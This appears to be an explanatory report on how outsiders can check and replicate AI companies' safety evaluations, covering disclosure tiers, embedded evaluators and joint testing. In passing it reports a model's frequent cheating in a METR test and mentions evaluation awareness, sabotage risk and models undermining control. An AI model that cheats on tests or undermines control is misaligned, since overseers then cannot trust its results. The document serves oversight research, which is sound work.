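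A small difference in a test's answer format can change how models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems with laboratory procedures. In that version, the model picked one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

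Both results may be right, because the easier version may have been unable to distinguish between the two models. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a team that didn't know about the two formats might have concluded that the results conflicted.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the average report was probably worse. However, the sample was small, the reports are now well over a year old, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was improving. Applying the criteria also took some judgement. They discussed their disagreements as a group and asked the companies for comments before finalising the scores.

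### A report that nobody could replicate

Suppose a developer publishes this claim about an invented model, Orion: "Orion scored 52% on our private test of laboratory troubleshooting, while experts scored 62%. It therefore can't give expert-level help." Another team would have difficulty checking this claim.

| Missing detail | Problem for the other team | Could the developer safely publish it? |
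|---|---|---|
| Questions and marking scheme | It can't rerun the test | Only a small part |
| Model version and active safeguards | It may test a different version, or mistake refusals for ignorance | Yes |
| Answer format | It may give an easier or harder test | Yes |
| Prompts, tools and token limit | It can't tell whether better elicitation explains a higher score | Mostly |
| Number of questions and runs | It can't tell whether chance explains a different score | Yes |
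| Who the experts were, and their time limit | It can't find a comparable group | Yes |
| Score that would have changed the conclusion | It can't tell whether its own result contradicts the claim | Yes |

The number of questions matters even before anyone tries to replicate the result. If the test had 48 questions and Orion answered each one once, the 95% margin would be about 14 points either way. Orion's true score could be as high as 66%, which is above the experts' 62%, so the developer's conclusion wouldn't follow. With 480 questions, the margin would be about 4 points, and the gap would be much harder to explain by chance.

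Most of the missing details are harmless to publish. If the developer published them and kept only the questions and some of the elicitation methods secret, another team couldn't reproduce the 52%. But it could try to replicate the more important claim, that Orion does worse than experts, by writing its own troubleshooting questions and giving them to Orion and to similar experts.

### Three tiers of disclosure

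The May 2026 proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues is aimed at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and covers papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough, has adequate safeguards or falls below a danger threshold. They argue that researchers currently share the least evidence for the claims that matter most. Researchers typically share the code, the model and the test for an ordinary image-recognition result, but may share only a summary for a claim that outside experts found no dangerous uplift in weapons.

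Under the proposal, the authors of a paper would list each safety claim, describe exactly what they tested, and put the evidence in one of three tiers:

- **Public** is the default. The authors publish enough for anyone to rerun the test, and the claim carries its full weight.
- **Controlled** is for evidence that would be dangerous to publish. A confidential panel or approved auditors examine it, and the public gets a summary and the reviewers' verdict. The claim carries slightly less weight.
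- **Restricted** is for evidence too sensitive even for confidential review. The authors can mention the claim as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate controlled review with an invented paper, which claims that a model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts the claim with three reservations: the testers used no agent scaffold, they didn't check for evaluation awareness, and the automatic marker disagreed with most human markers on about 8% of a sample. If that rate held for the whole test, around 190 answers would have doubtful marks, which could change the verdict if the model were close to the threshold.

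The panel's five to seven members would together spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper, or roughly one working day per member. That should be enough time to find weaknesses like these three, but hardly enough to write and run new tasks. In a controlled review, the panel would therefore usually inspect the evidence rather than replicate the results.

One objection is that some safety evidence is too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the proposal never forces anyone to publish it, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in private. To address concerns that a panel might leak secrets or favour the companies, they propose fixed terms, records of who has seen what, and a ban on members reviewing anyone they have worked with in the past five years. These rules would help but would also shrink an already small pool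 of qualified reviewers. The trial would be limited to five papers per conference.

Another objection is that a model may behave differently in real use, so a reproducible test proves little. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that uncertainty about real use would remain, but argue that a precise description of the test would at least let readers see where that uncertainty comes from.

Companies might also respond by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues think that developers want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a developer unable to satisfy even a confidential panel has revealed something about its claim. This is their least convincing reply, because developers usually justify releases in system cards and risk reports, which no conference reviews, and the proposal explicitly doesn't cover the governance of releases. The rule would affect releases only if a regulator also adopted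 it.

If a regulator did so, it should apply the rule for restricted evidence only to reassuring claims. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a test too sensitive to share should still act on the result. OpenAI would not have made anyone safer by waiting for an outside panel to agree before it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra.

### How outsiders can check secret evidence

Developers can give public institutes early access to a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of o3 to the US and UK institutes for their own tests. An institute can use secret tasks, and it doesn't depend on the developer for income. But the public learns little if the institute's methods and results also stay secret.

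Secret testing is a particular problem in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August but still hadn't published it on 10 September. Neither the companies nor the government had to release the results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive". Without the framework, outsiders could not tell what Astra had been tested for or what would have counted as failing.

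Institutes in different countries can also run joint tests, and an international network exists for this work. The institutes can share secret tasks and compare their scores. Close agreement would show that they could reproduce the score, and if they disagreed, they could look for the cause. Suppose one institute finds that a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and another finds that it solves 45 of the same tasks. The second institute could rerun the tasks with the first one's scaffold. If the score rose to about 60, the scaffold would explain the gap, and if it stayed near 45, the institutes could compare their marking or model versions next.

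A private organisation can write its own test and keep the questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. SecureBio has run four of its own question sets on an early version of a model and reported which version and reasoning setting it used. If it used the same questions on models from several developers, it could compare the models fairly. Other researchers would still need some way to check the questions. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to record the questions.

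Reviewers can also examine a developer's reasoning without rerunning the tests. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of a later Anthropic report. Its reviewers tried to point out where secret evidence had influenced their conclusions. Such a review can reveal a weak argument or a misleading redaction, but METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had recorded a score wrongly.

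Favourable outside checks are harder to interpret when the developer must approve publication. If outsiders carry out ten checks and the developer blocks the three that contradict it, the public sees only the seven that agree with it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The published report included Sol's frequent cheating, so the approval rule evidently didn't keep out all bad news.

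METR had more freedom in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers still can't see the redacted material, but they know whether METR thought it mattered.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", which could let evaluators see unreleased models, failed runs and the discussions behind a decision. The two companies have since kept their promises to different degrees.

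Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators, but wouldn't see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that METR got laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as openly as to colleagues.

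Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information agreed in advance, and METR can publicly describe, in general terms, what it removed. But Anthropic puts its outside evaluators in three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture is more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it could lose a valuable partner if it writes a harsh report.

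OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research would examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine its safeguards.
- METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, would review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
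- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help to monitor and debug training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and early versions of models, depending on each assessor's needs. Goodfire would publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

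The arrangement falls short of employee-like access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

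Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

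An assessor who wants to rerun a test needs access to the model, code and data more than to staff messages. But messages and informal conversations could reveal that staff left out an inconvenient run or disagreed about a result. An assessor who sees only what OpenAI selects can confirm that a test gave the reported score without learning that four similar tests gave worse scores.

The publishing terms are better than the access terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would work at OpenAI for four months and could publicly explain the limits on their work. As thezvi quotes the terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm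 something, Apollo can say so publicly.

### Independent testing and replication

An independent test replicates an earlier result only if it addresses the same claim. Suppose a developer finds that its model can't help novices grow a virus, and an outside team finds that the model refuses most requests about nerve agents. Both findings are reassuring, but the second doesn't replicate the first, because it provides no evidence about whether the model can help novices grow a virus.

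OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each company used its own tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at choosing which instructions to follow when instructions conflicted, but did less well when testers tried to get around their training. These were useful outside opinions, but neither company was checking a specific result the other had reported.

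The table compares this exercise with some of the other checks.

| Check | What the outsiders examine | Is it a replication? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each other's models, with their own tests | No, because they didn't set out to check a shared claim |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | The evidence and reasoning behind a risk judgement | No, unless METR also gathers its own evidence |
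| SecureBio's question sets | A model's biological knowledge | Yes, if the developer makes the same claim from its own tests |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four stated claims about whether models undermine control | It could be, if Apollo's own tests support the claims |

Apollo's assessment is promising because it starts from specific claims, for example that strong evaluations and red-teaming don't lead the models to undermine control. For a replication, OpenAI would have to publish how it tested each claim and how often it found a problem. Apollo would then need to decide, before seeing its own results, what rate would contradict OpenAI's.

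*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce won't necessarily replicate anything in its first six weeks, but this work may be just as valuable as replication, because rerunning the tests won't help if they miss most deception.
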